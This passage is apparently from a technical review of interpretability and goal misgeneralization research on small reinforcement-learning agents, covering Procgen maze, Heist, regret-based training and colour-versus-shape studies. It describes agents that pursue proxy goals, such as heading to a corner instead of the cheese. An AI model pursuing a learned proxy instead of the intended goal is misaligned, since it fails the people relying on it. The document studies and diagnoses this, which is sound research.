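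Probes therefore need a baseline, as *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* shows. It studies a transformer with 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Probes for the agent's current goal were highly accurate, but so were baseline probes, because the agent's observation and inventory often make it clear what to do next. Using the probes' weights as steering vectors didn't make the agent pursue other goals. Editing a small subset of the network's weights worked better.

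None of the maze probes has passed a test of this kind. The activation edits at the steering layer are much better evidence that the maze network uses the cheese's position, because they change what the mouse does.

### An agent with several targets

The maze has only one kind of target, so its network never has to choose between objects. A master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, studies how an agent trained on Heist represents which object to pursue. In this Procgen game, the agent must collect up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, to open the matching locks and reach a gem.

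The researchers used a network with five convolutional layers, based on the design in *Understanding RL Vision*. They trained it with PPO for about 800 million steps. They used unlimited levels because the small network didn't learn the game from a fixed set of a few hundred. The trained agent earned an average reward of 9.99.

They first placed the agent at the foot of a T-shaped maze and recorded one run. At every step they also ran the network on three copies of the image, each with a different object at the end of the maze. They compared each channel's average activation for the blue key, green key, red key and gem.

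The same channels were active for all four objects, at different levels, rather than a separate set for each. Over the run, the average activations for the four objects rose and fell together, with a mean correlation of 0.956 in the third layer studied (conv3a) and 0.931 in the next (conv4a). The level of activation therefore seemed to show which object was the target.

### Uniform offsets

If the level marks the target, adding the same number to every activation in a layer might change the target. The researchers tested this in a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks. Without an edit, the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time, as its training would suggest. Adding 4.8 throughout conv4a made it go for the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key 52% of the time.

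This edit is much cruder than the cheese vector, but it worked far better in Heist than steering vectors for particular objects did. The agent could still navigate, although it more often collected nothing at the largest offsets.

The offsets don't map to targets in a simple way. Selecting the red key required a negative offset in conv4a, while an offset of +0.30 in conv2a sent the agent to it 75% of the time. Offsets in conv4a sent the agent to the gem at most 3% of the time, compared with 50% in the first layer. The researchers found these values by trying many and say they are difficult to predict. Since they report the best result of each search, new trials at the same offsets might succeed slightly less often.

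### Clamping parts of the maze

The researchers followed the channels through whole games to explain the offsets. Activations were strongly negative along the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected an object, the activations around that object jumped to nearly zero. The average activation in one conv4a channel rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 near the end.

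They call this spatial gating. A positive offset makes the layer resemble its state later in a game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. The explanation works less well for negative offsets, which should resemble an even earlier stage but produce a preference for the red key, the last in the order. The researchers say they are still unsure about this.

They tested the mechanism by clamping activations, or holding them at zero, in chosen regions. When they clamped three arms of the cross, the agent went to the fourth every time, though no wall blocked the others. It avoided the clamped arms whatever objects they contained, so the signal represents places rather than objects. By removing channels one at a time, the researchers found that a set of 13 of the 32 channels was enough to produce this effect. Removing one more lowered the success rate by up to 25%.

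Clamping these activations to zero gives the study's best causal evidence, because zero is a normal value for them. Most successful single-channel edits needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal play, and the offsets also put the layer in states it doesn't normally reach, so the caveat about the +5.5 edit to channel 55 applies to them too.

It is unclear why clamping the negative values to zero had an effect, since a ReLU directly after the layer would do the same. Either the next step uses the negative values before any ReLU, or the clamped regions also contained positive values that mattered. Clamping only the negative activations would distinguish between these explanations.

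### Target and direction in Heist

The researchers also trained two linear probes on each layer of the Heist network, one for the current target and one for the direction of movement. The last three rows are fully connected layers.

| Layer | Direction accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| conv1a | 25.1% | 20.0% |
| conv2a | 42.7% | 96.6% |
| conv3a | 63.6% | 99.3% |
| conv4a | 51.7% | 97.6% |
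| fc1 | 62.9% | 87.5% |
| fc2 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| fc3 | 21.1% | 20.4% |

They conclude that the network first identifies the target and then computes how to reach it. The target column supports this fairly well. The direction column supports it less clearly, because accuracy is already 63.6% at conv3a, falls in the next layer, and ends only 3.7 points higher at fc2.

The first row shows that a low probe score is weak evidence that a layer lacks information. The image shows which keys are left, and single channels in conv1a detected the blue key, the red key or the gem with over 90% accuracy. A probe with access to the whole layer could in principle use those channels, yet it did worse than chance, so its training must have missed information that was there.

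The near-chance score at fc3, in the last row, also suggests a problem with the probe or its labels more than a loss of information, because an agent that nearly always finishes its levels must encode the direction of its next move in its action probabilities. The researchers instead say that both kinds of information collapse at fc3 as the network compresses them into those probabilities and a value estimate.

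### Sparse autoencoders

Perhaps each shared channel is a mixture of several cleaner signals, one per object. To check, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on conv3a and conv4a. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a set of activations *x* as a combination of learned features *f*, most of which should be zero at any moment. Its training typically minimizes

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*f*ᵢ|,

where *x̂* is the reconstruction and λ sets the penalty for using many features at once. The researchers allowed four times as many features as channels, or 128 features for 32 channels, and trained five autoencoders for each layer.

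When the reconstructions replaced the real activations, the agent's performance was 99.6% of the original for conv4a and 102% for conv3a. But the features were no more specific than the channels, since a single feature could still send the agent to several different objects, depending on how high the researchers set its activation. They conclude that encoding the target by activation strength is a real property of the network.

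That conclusion is plausible, but the test is weaker than it looks. An autoencoder with 128 non-negative features can copy 32 channels exactly, using one feature for each channel's positive values and another for its negative values. The sparsity penalty is supposed to prevent this, but the near-perfect reconstruction raises the question of how strong the penalty was. These autoencoders also treated each grid position separately, so they couldn't learn a feature that extends over a region, even though the gating mechanism works by region.

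There is no confirmed sparse autoencoder for the region-5 maze weights. Trim and Grayston's clusters suggest that the early layers are a good place to try one, because the cheese is distinct there but has no channel of its own.

### Dedicated or shared channels?

The Heist researchers contrast their shared channels with the maze network's dedicated cheese channels, and suggest that agents with one goal may represent targets differently from agents with several. The contrast may be partly an effect of the game. Cheese is the only target in the maze, so a channel for cheese and a channel for whatever the agent should go to would behave identically. Nobody has shown that the maze channels represent cheese specifically rather than any target.

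The two studies also measured different things. Mini and colleagues looked at where in a channel the activity was, while the T-maze experiment averaged each channel over all positions. Averaging is good for finding differences in a channel's overall activity, but it is poor at detecting maps of location because moving a spot of high activity from one side of the grid to the other barely changes the average.

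| | Region-5 maze network | Heist network |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Cheese | Up to three keys, then a gem |
| Convolutional layers | 15 | 5 |
| Training steps | 200 million | About 800 million |
| Training levels | 100,000 | Unlimited |

Any row of this table could account for some of the difference. A deeper network has more layers in which to separate objects into their own channels, and longer training could make a representation either more compact or more specialised. The Heist results also come mostly from one checkpoint. The researchers found spatial gating at other stages of training, but the roles of particular channels changed.

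Training the full-size, 15-layer network on Heist and the five-layer network on Maze would separate the effect of the game from that of the architecture. The first run should be feasible, since the researchers say the full-size network can learn Heist even from a limited set of levels. If that network also used shared channels on Heist, the number of targets would be the more likely cause.

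## Do the same behaviours appear when the agents are retrained?

Agents trained later by other researchers, using different code, still go to the corner instead of the cheese. Their choices between colours and shapes vary much more from one training run to the next. Most of the findings about the region-5 network's internals have not been confirmed in a second network.

Langosco and colleagues report that their agents misgeneralized consistently across several training seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a training run. Three later studies trained new agents, over 1,000 in the largest, and examined only their behaviour, not their activations.

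### The corner proxy in new code

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the maze experiment in JAX, a library for fast numerical computing. They kept PPO and a network based on IMPALA, but their game, Cheese in the Corner, differs from the Procgen maze in several ways:

| | Original maze | Cheese in the Corner |
|---|---|---|
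| Size in squares | 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 | Always 13 × 13 |
| Walls | Kruskal's algorithm, no loops | Each square is a wall with probability 25% |
| Mouse's start | Bottom-left corner | Random free square |
| Usual place of the cheese in training | Top-right corner | Top-left corner |
| Input | 64 × 64 colour image | 15 × 15 grid with separate channels for walls, mouse and cheese |
| Longest episode | 500 steps | 128 steps |

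The fixed size makes the corner proxy easier to learn than in the original, because the corner is always at the same place in the input. The cheese is also easier to detect, because it has its own input channel. Difficulty detecting the cheese therefore doesn't explain why an agent would ignore it here, though it might have in the original game, where the cheese was only a few yellow pixels.

The researchers call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can be as good as possible at going to the corner and still do badly at getting the cheese. In practice, these are nearly all the levels with the cheese outside the corner. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training, α, from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They trained eight agents at each setting, each for 200 million steps.

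With ordinary training, the agents misgeneralized until α reached about 10%. They still did well when the cheese was in the corner and still reached the corner when it was elsewhere, so they hadn't just become incompetent.

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough to make a large difference. The two thresholds are hard to compare because the new study also used a learning rate and an entropy bonus ten times smaller than in the original experiments.

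Distinguishing levels may have little effect when they are rare, because they contribute little to the average reward. Suppose the reward for a level is between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always goes to the corner does as well as possible on the other 99%, so its average reward is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore produce this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general version, with α in place of 1%. Their theorem shows only that ordinary training can produce a corner-seeking agent, but this happened often in the experiments.

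### Choosing levels by regret

The same study tested a way to make the rare levels count for more. An agent's regret on a level is the best reward that any agent could expect there minus the reward that this agent can expect:

regret(π, level) = max<sub>π′</sub> *V*(π′, level) − *V*(π, level),

where *V* is the expected discounted reward and π is the agent's policy. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest on the worst mix of levels that an adversary could choose for it.

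If the cheese is 20 steps from the mouse and not on the way to the corner, the best possible reward with a discount of 0.999 is 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98. An agent that goes to the corner and stays there gets no reward, so its regret is also about 0.98, compared with zero when the cheese is in the corner. An adversary that selects for high regret will therefore choose levels with the cheese elsewhere, and the agent will train on them.

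If an agent can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the test levels. This is the study's second theorem, and it rules out the corner-seeking agent when ε is small. The theorem assumes that the adversary can find the worst levels and that the reward is correct on them.

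The adversary needs to select levels by regret, which is the best possible reward minus the agent's reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that simply selected levels where the agent scored badly. Random walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 18% of levels with the cheese in the corner, and no agent can score on those. In most settings, the adversary filled about 80% of its collection with such levels, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary task. An impossible level has zero regret, so maximizing regret does not favor it.

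Real training can only approximate this adversary. The simpler of the two methods in the study keeps a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them. The other method, ACCEL, also creates similar levels by making small changes to stored ones. In the main experiments these changes never moved the cheese, so they could produce more distinguishing levels from those already found but couldn't produce the first one.

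Both methods generalized correctly in Cheese in the Corner when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10%. When the researchers gave ACCEL each level's exact best reward, it worked at every share above zero that they tested, down to one level in 100,000. With no distinguishing levels, it worked only in a variant that could move the cheese.

The exact best reward is rarely available outside such simple games. Without it, the software estimates regret as the highest reward the agent has received on a level minus its current average. If the agent has never reached the cheese on a level, this estimate is zero, even though the true regret may be close to 1. The estimate therefore depends on the agent sometimes finding the cheese by accident. That works reasonably well in the maze, but in the study's version of the keys-and-chests game, the agent is unlikely to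 get high rewards on distinguishing levels by chance, and ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

The researchers tested one maze agent from each setting with the cheese on each free square of a fixed maze in turn. Some of the better-trained agents got the cheese almost everywhere but still missed it at a few particular positions. An average score over random mazes can easily hide a failure like this.

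The study also included a game in which the proxy was an object instead of a place. The cheese usually lay on a dish, whose position appeared in six identical input channels, while the cheese had only one. When the researchers gave the dish a single channel, even ordinary training was fairly robust when few levels distinguished the cheese from the dish. Adding channels for the dish made training much more likely to produce an agent that went for the dish. What an agent learns to pursue can therefore depend on how its input encodes the objects, which also matters for the yellow-line agent.

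### The yellow line and the red line

The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. These trials estimate the agent's rate to within about six percentage points either way, but they don't measure how much it would change with retraining.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) started with the original code and found a problem with the test. The game draws each level at 512 × 512 pixels and then shrinks it to 64 × 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, the gem disappeared completely about 20% of the time and the red line about half the time, so in many trials the agent had no line to choose.

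This weakens the 89% result but probably doesn't remove it. If the line was invisible in half the trials and the agent always took the gem in those, it would still have had to choose the gem in about 78% of the others to reach 89% overall. This rough estimate leaves out the trials in which the gem was invisible.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler game, with mazes of 5 × 5 squares, no dead ends, and objects drawn in pure colours that stayed visible after shrinking. One training run took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes.

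The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line and differed only in their training seeds. Over 1,000 test levels each, most strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, but several had no preference and navigated just as well. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

The explanation they propose is that the agents don't receive "yellow" as a single colour. The image has separate red, green and blue channels, and pure yellow is full brightness in red and green with nothing in blue. During training, an agent can find the yellow line by using either the red channel or the green one, and both work equally well. Which one it uses then affects which test objects it can detect. The table shows this for a black background:

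| Test objects | Visible in the red channel | Visible in the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Both | Gem only |
| Green line and yellow gem | Gem only | Both |
| Red line and green line | Red line only | Green line only |

An agent that uses only the green channel would go to the gem in the first test because it can't see the red line. It would seem to prefer colour over shape even if it had learned the shape. In the second test, both objects are equally bright in the green channel, and only their shapes differ.

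To check this, the researchers trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds. When choosing between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. If the explanation is right, agents that favour green over red should also favour the yellow gem over the red line. They tended to, but the first preference accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second (*R*² = 0.56). One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it had apparently learned something about shape as well as colour.

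Another result fits the explanation badly. A red line on a black background appears only in the red channel, so agents trained on it must rely on that channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected these agents to prefer a yellow line to a red gem, because both are fully bright in the red channel and only the line has the right shape. Instead, the 100 agents split about evenly, and the researchers say they can't explain why. The choice of channel is therefore a good but incomplete explanation of the colour preference.

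### Rare agents

The same researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, and gave each agent 11 different choices between two objects. A few agents behaved unlike the rest. For example, only one of the 512 was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

A search through this many results for extremes will find some. But each agent played 1,000 levels per choice, so a strong preference is unlikely to be due to chance in the test. One agent's preferences among three colours went in a circle, but they were all close to 50%, and the researchers dismiss the pattern as almost certainly a statistical artefact.

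These outliers limit what a few repeated runs can show. If a behaviour appears in one training run in 512, eight runs have only about a 1.6% chance of including it. Eight runs are enough to detect something as common as corner-seeking, but they can't rule out other behaviours in agents trained the same way.

### Agents trained on two goals in turn

Retraining with a different seed shows how much an agent's preference varies when the rest of the training stays the same. Brown and Young (2026) changed the training itself in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* to find out how an agent's history affects what it later pursues.

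Their mazes have 8 × 8 squares, each drawn 16 pixels wide so that the shapes of objects are visible. The goal is a single object that is black, red or blue and has one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring). The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then trained eight copies of each agent further, each on a different red or black goal, which gave 12 + 12 × 8 = 108 agents. They trained another 190 agents with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, for a total of 298.

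The tests added a new colour and two new shapes, giving 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

The agents were mostly consistent in choosing between two unfamiliar objects, even though training had only rewarded going to one kind of object at a time. For each agent, the researchers scored every object using the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two players' scores predicts who wins. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties.

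Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. The yellow-line agent, by contrast, seemed to follow colour. The two studies used different networks and drew their objects differently, which may explain the difference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found that changing only the background altered how often agents preferred a line to the gem, so it isn't safe to assume that either colour or shape matters more to maze agents in general.

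After training on a second goal, agents still valued the colour and shape of the first, even when the second goal had neither. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new features. For instance, an agent trained on a red object and then on a red cross can already find the cross by its colour, so it has less need to learn the shape.

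This makes it more plausible that the region-5 mouse kept an early habit of going to the corner while it learned to seek cheese, a guess made in the ARENA capstone. But Brown and Young trained their agents in two stages with different rewards, whereas the region-5 network was trained in one stage, and nobody has published a record of which of its two tendencies it learned first.

### Predicting preferences from training

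Brown and Young also built a small model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It describes each agent with ten numbers and simulates how training changes them. The part that carries over from one agent to another is a fitted table of similarities between features. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains fully on goal *g*, the model gives another object *o* the value

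*v*(*o*) = *v*(*g*) × *K*(*o*, *g*) / *K*(*g*, *g*),

where *K* adds up the similarities between each feature of one object and each feature of the other.

For an agent trained on a red cross, the table gives *K*(*g*, *g*) = 4.516 (red with red) + 8.882 (cross with cross) − 2 × 0.414 (red with cross, counted twice) = 12.57. The same sum gives 7.87 for a blue cross and 3.66 for a red diamond, which are 63% and 29% of the value for the original goal. The model therefore predicts that the agent will usually follow the shape rather than the colour.

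The full model had a prediction error of 0.151, compared with 0.368 for assigning every outcome the same probability. The error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed ones. A version that used only the last stage of training had an error of 0.204, so the earlier stage matters too. A version given both goals but not their order did almost as well as the full model, at 0.153. Order had visible effects in some cases but explains little of the overall variation.

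The study's main weakness is that it used only one training seed for each training history. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing the seed alone can reverse a preference, so a difference between two individual agents may have nothing to do with the goals they were trained on. For example, the study's agent trained on a red cross preferred the cross shape to the colour red, while its agent trained on a red diamond preferred the colour. Averages over dozens of agents, such as the general preference for shape, are much more reliable.

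### What has recurred, and what has not been repeated

The table below covers the main findings about the CoinRun and maze agents. "None confirmed" means that a finding has no confirmed repeat in an independently trained network, though someone may have tried.

| Finding | Evidence from other training runs | Evidence from other code |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs past the coin to the end of the level | Several agents | Yes |
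| Agent goes to the corner instead of the cheese | Several agents | Yes |
| Agent prefers a yellow gem to a red line | Most of 100 agents, with exceptions | Same game, simplified |
| Agent gets the cheese less often when it is far from the corner | 13 region-*n* networks | None confirmed |
| Subtracting the cheese vector reduces cheese-seeking | Nearly all the region-*n* networks | None confirmed |
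| Changing one activation in channel 55 redirects the mouse | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| Adding the top-right vector sends the mouse to the corner | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| Channels 121 and 73 stand for "up" and "right" | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| Linear probes can read the distance to the cheese | None confirmed | None confirmed |

The region-*n* networks are an imperfect substitute for retraining, because each had a different training run and a different rule for placing the cheese. When two of them behave differently, as the region-5 and region-6 networks did when the researchers added their cheese vectors, either the training run or the placement rule could be the cause. Training several region-5 networks with different seeds would show how much of that difference is due to chance.

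Anyone trying to repeat the channel findings in a retrained agent would have to identify channels by their function, not their index. Any network that seeks cheese will very likely have some channels that track it. It is much less certain that there would be about eleven of them, or that changing a single activation would be enough to redirect the mouse. The yellow-line agents are a reason for caution, since they all learned the same task to a similar standard but still seem to have relied on different parts of the image.

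## What can a small network in a coarse maze not show?

Some limits come from the image, the mazes and the design of the network, so training more maze networks would not remove them. Each one rules out particular conclusions, and researchers could relax most of them by changing the game.

### One activation for several squares

The game grid has 25 × 25 squares, the image has 64 × 64 pixels, and each channel at the steering layer has 16 × 16 positions. A square is therefore 2.56 pixels wide, while one position in a channel stands for 4 pixels, or about 1.56 squares, in each direction. (An activation can depend on a much larger patch of the image, but its position marks the middle of that patch.)

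To choose which activation to edit, Mini and colleagues map one grid linearly onto the other. Number the columns of squares from 0 to 24, and suppose the software picks the position that contains the centre of the target square. For column *i*, that position is

⌊(*i* + 0.5) × 16/25⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The table shows the result for six neighbouring columns.

| Column of squares | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
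|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before rounding down | 1.60 | 2.24 | 2.88 | 3.52 | 4.16 | 4.80 |
| Position in the channel | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Columns 3 and 4 both map to position 2, so in any row, an edit aimed at column 3 changes the same activation as an edit aimed at column 4. The later layers receive identical numbers, so the mouse must behave identically. Some columns have to share a position because 25 columns map to 16 positions, and a different rounding rule would only change which ones. Under the current rule, nine pairs of columns share a position and seven columns have their own. The same applies to rows, so only 7 × 7 = 49 of the 625 squares have their own activation.

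The fact that several squares share one activation matters most at a fork. In the largest mazes, the cells are in even-numbered rows and columns, and the openings between them are one square away. Counting rows from the bottom, the activation for columns 3 and 4 and rows 3 and 4 covers a cell, the square to its left, the square below it, and a square that is always wall. If the maze forks at that cell, editing this activation could equally mean "stop at the fork", "take one step left" or "take one step down". Neighbouring cells are two squares apart and always fall under different activations, so researchers can still target one branch by editing an activation farther along it.

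Sharing also affects the retargeting scores. The 13 columns of a 13 × 13 maze map to only eight positions, so its 97 free squares share at most 64 different edits. An average over all 97 targets therefore counts some edits more than once and is less precise than an average over 97 different edits would be.

The network may still represent exactly which square the cheese is on. Cheese in column 4 covers pixels 10.24 to 12.8 and spills slightly into the pixels of position 3, while cheese in column 3 spills slightly into those of position 1. The network can combine small differences like these across neighbouring positions and 128 channels, so a spot in channel 55 that looks the same for two squares doesn't show that the network fails to distinguish them.

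### What the padding adds

Because Procgen pads small mazes instead of enlarging them, a 3 × 3 maze is less than eight pixels wide, and its nine squares map to four positions in each channel. Across the 12 equally common sizes, the maze fills 39% of the grid on average, and the rest is padding. An average over a whole channel therefore includes a lot of activity from the padding, and the amount depends on the maze's size.

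The padding also shifts the maze's top-right corner, from column 13 of the grid in the smallest mazes to column 24 in the largest. Over all of the region-5 network's training, the cheese appeared in a diagonal band from the middle of the image to its top-right corner.

"Outside the training region" can therefore mean outside the maze's top-right 5 × 5 squares or outside the part of the image where the network saw cheese during training. Cheese in the exact middle of a 25 × 25 maze is far outside those squares, but the network saw cheese in that part of the image when it trained on small mazes. Cheese in the bottom left of a 25 × 25 maze is outside the training region in both senses.

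The behavioural statistics hardly distinguish the two. Mini and colleagues included only one measure of the cheese's position in the image, its distance from the bottom-left corner of the grid. On its own, this distance predicted the outcome with 71.3% accuracy, no better than always guessing "cheese". That is some evidence against a simple effect of image position, but the measure is crude because it gives the same value to cheese in the top left and cheese in the bottom right. A better test would keep the cheese at one place in the image and vary the size of the maze around it.

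### Only one route to each target

In a maze without loops, a mouse that reaches the cheese must have followed the only direct route, but its success doesn't show how the network found that route.

A simple procedure can solve such a maze. It turns every free square with only one free neighbour into wall, unless the square holds the mouse or the cheese, and repeats this until nothing changes. A side branch three squares long disappears after three rounds, and eventually only the direct route remains. The procedure never predicts the result of a move or compares two routes. Each round uses only neighbouring squares, which suits a convolution well. It is unknown whether the maze network does anything like this, but the example shows that solving these mazes doesn't require planning.

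An agent can also succeed by luck. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on masked images to find what score was possible without seeing the game. In hard mode, the blind agents scored about 4 out of 10 in Maze and 5 out of 10 in CoinRun. Since the only reward in either game is 10, they must have found the cheese in about 40% of mazes and the coin in about half the CoinRun levels.

Small mazes probably explain much of the Maze score. In the 5 × 5 mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, even an agent that moved at random usually reached an object within the 500-step limit. It took 96 steps on average, compared with 4 for a trained agent. The number of steps therefore measures skill better than the success rate does, at least in small mazes.

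Even an agent that never looks ahead can earn nearly the full reward, because it can step back after a wrong move and lose almost nothing to discounting.

Mazes with loops, like those in the version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, would give the agent a choice of routes, and the best policy may follow any of the shortest. But loops alone might not teach an agent to compare routes. If one route takes 6 steps and another takes 14, a discount of 0.999 makes the longer one worth only 0.8% less. At 0.97 the difference would be 22%, which would give PPO a much stronger training signal in favour of the shorter route.

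### Planning and memory

Researchers have often studied planning in agents like these with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes to read a recurrent agent's future moves from its activations. They then edited those activations to make the agent take the longer of two routes, which worked in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for edits based on random probes. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) analyse the same kind of network.

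The route experiment has no equivalent in an ordinary Procgen maze, which never has a second direct route. Researchers could still train a probe to read the mouse's future route from the maze network. A successful probe would show that the network had found the route, but not that it had considered others. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. In a maze without loops, it is hard to test whether the agent evaluates alternative routes.

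The maze network's lack of memory doesn't rule out planning. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a residual network without recurrence, so a network may be able to plan within a single pass from image to action.

Langosco and colleagues write that their work doesn't demonstrate or address mesa-optimization, in which a trained model learns to run an optimization process. An agent can pursue the wrong goal without running such a process, so it is a mistake to cite the CoinRun or maze agents as examples of mesa-optimization.

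The network has no memory, so it cannot itself carry a goal from one step to the next. Its action probabilities depend only on the current image. If researchers delete the cheese after the mouse has taken three steps towards it, the maze agent will act exactly as if the maze had never contained any cheese. An agent with memory might continue to where the cheese had been.

The network also doesn't retain edits to its activations. Once researchers stop adding a steering vector, the only effect that can remain is that the mouse may be in a different part of the maze. Experiments on this agent therefore can't show whether an edit would permanently change a goal that an agent remembers.

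A recording can still give the impression that the mouse has committed itself. If it turns towards the cheese at the decision square with probability 0.6 and takes each later step in that direction with probability 0.95, it will seem to hesitate and then make up its mind. But a mouse that started on one of the later squares would have the same probability of 0.95, because the image would be the same. The higher probability comes from the mouse's position, whereas in another agent it might come from memory.

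Procgen's memory version of Maze offers a way around this limit. Cobbe and colleagues designed the standard games to need little or no memory, and agents score about the same with or without it. In the memory version, the world is larger and the agent sees only a small patch around itself. A recurrent agent trained there with cheese near one corner would have to remember where it had been, and researchers could test whether it also remembers what it is heading for. The existing checkpoints have no recurrent part, so this would require new training.

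### Goals that coincide during training

Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. Amin and Singh described two forms of the problem in 2016. In the first, different rewards are equivalent in every situation. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which policy is best. In the second, different rewards fit all the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour in new situations, and more observations of the same kind can't tell them apart.

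The fixed-corner maze has several instances of this second form of the problem. The mouse always starts in the bottom left, so an agent that goes up and right, or gets as far as possible from the start, will also tend to end up near the cheese.

An agent that regularly reaches the corner of large mazes must be doing something better than going up or right whenever it can. An agent without memory that followed that rule would enter dead ends that lead up or to the right, and go straight back in each time it backed out. The successful agent could still have a general tendency to move up and to the right, combined with some ability to recognise dead ends.

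"Far from the start" is harder to reject as an explanation in the original game. The square with the longest route from the start isn't always in the top-right corner, so researchers could select mazes where that square is in the bottom right and see where the fixed-corner agent goes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version provides indirect evidence against this explanation. The mouse starts on a random square, which makes getting far from the start a poor way to find the cheese, yet the agents still learned to go to the usual corner. Direction remains a possible explanation in that version because the usual corner is the top left, which is never below or to the right of the mouse.

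Langosco and colleagues call the CoinRun agent's goal a directional proxy and the maze agent's goal a location proxy. They supported the first label by letting the character walk through the end wall, but they describe no comparable test for the maze. They say showing one plausible proxy is enough for their purposes, which is reasonable, since the agent would be pursuing the wrong goal under any of these descriptions. Anyone searching the network for a representation of "the corner" needs better evidence that the agent is pursuing a corner.

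The scrolling view in CoinRun creates a similar difficulty, because the coin and the end wall both come into view from the right after the same long run. The blind agents' score of 5 out of 10 also suggests that an agent can earn a lot of reward, probably by moving right and jumping, before it learns to recognise coins. PPO may therefore strengthen rightward movement long before the coin can influence the policy.

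The *Procgen Benchmark* documentation lists a `center_agent` setting that can show the full level instead of a view centred on the character, though it warns users to change this at their own risk. New CoinRun agents trained with the full view could see the coin from the first step. If they still ran past coins in unusual places, the scrolling view would be a less likely cause of that behaviour. Changing the setting for an existing agent would be much less informative, because every image would be unlike those it was trained on.

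### Does the size of the network matter?

In 2019, Cobbe and colleagues compared IMPALA networks with one, two and four times the standard number of channels, along with a smaller, older network called Nature-CNN. The larger networks learned faster and did better on new levels, although the benefit varied between games. Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train. If the maze networks have the widths inferred earlier from public code, they match the largest network in that comparison, so they are not especially small for this benchmark.

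These results don't show whether a larger network would be more likely to go for the cheese. Cobbe and colleagues (2019) measured reward on new levels of the same kind as the training levels. In the fixed-corner maze, a larger network could learn to go to the corner faster, score better by that measure, and still ignore cheese anywhere else.

More recently, Bush and colleagues probed Sokoban agents of different sizes. In their main agent, which has three recurrent layers, probes could read the agent's future moves and future box pushes from every layer. In an agent with nine layers, future moves were clearly readable only in the last two layers, and future box pushes only in layers 6 to 8. They trained the nine-layer agent for less than half as long, so depth may not be the only reason for the difference.

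If maze agents behave similarly, a larger network that seeks cheese would probably also track the cheese's position, but perhaps not in a layer halfway through. How easily researchers could find that information also depends on the architecture. Mini and colleagues relied on the match between positions in the maze and positions in a channel. Bush and colleagues assumed a similar match between the game board and the activations. They warn that this assumption is unlikely to hold for every agent, and that when it doesn't hold, researchers would need to probe all of a layer's activations together.

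The evidence from transformers is mixed and mostly concerns methods. Activation addition works on GPT-2-XL, which is more than 400 times as large, but steering vectors taken from probes failed on the transformer that plays Craftax. No confirmed study has trained a transformer on these mazes with reinforcement learning and looked for an equivalent of channel 55. Bush and colleagues write that, even for planning, it is unknown whether a generic agent can learn it in a generic environment.

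### The case for small testbeds

Mini and colleagues chose the maze network because it misgeneralizes, its behaviour is easy to understand as a choice between places, and it is still large enough to be hard to interpret. In a maze, researchers can also compute the position of the cheese, the direct route and the correct next step exactly, so they can tell when an interpretation is wrong. It is much harder to check an interpretation of how nice a language model is.

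Repeating experiments also takes little compute. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that a standard training run of 200 million steps takes about 24 hours on a GPU, plus 60 hours of CPU time. The easy mode needs only 25 million steps and about 3 GPU hours. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained small maze agents more than a hundred times to see how much their preferences vary, which few research groups could do with a large language model.

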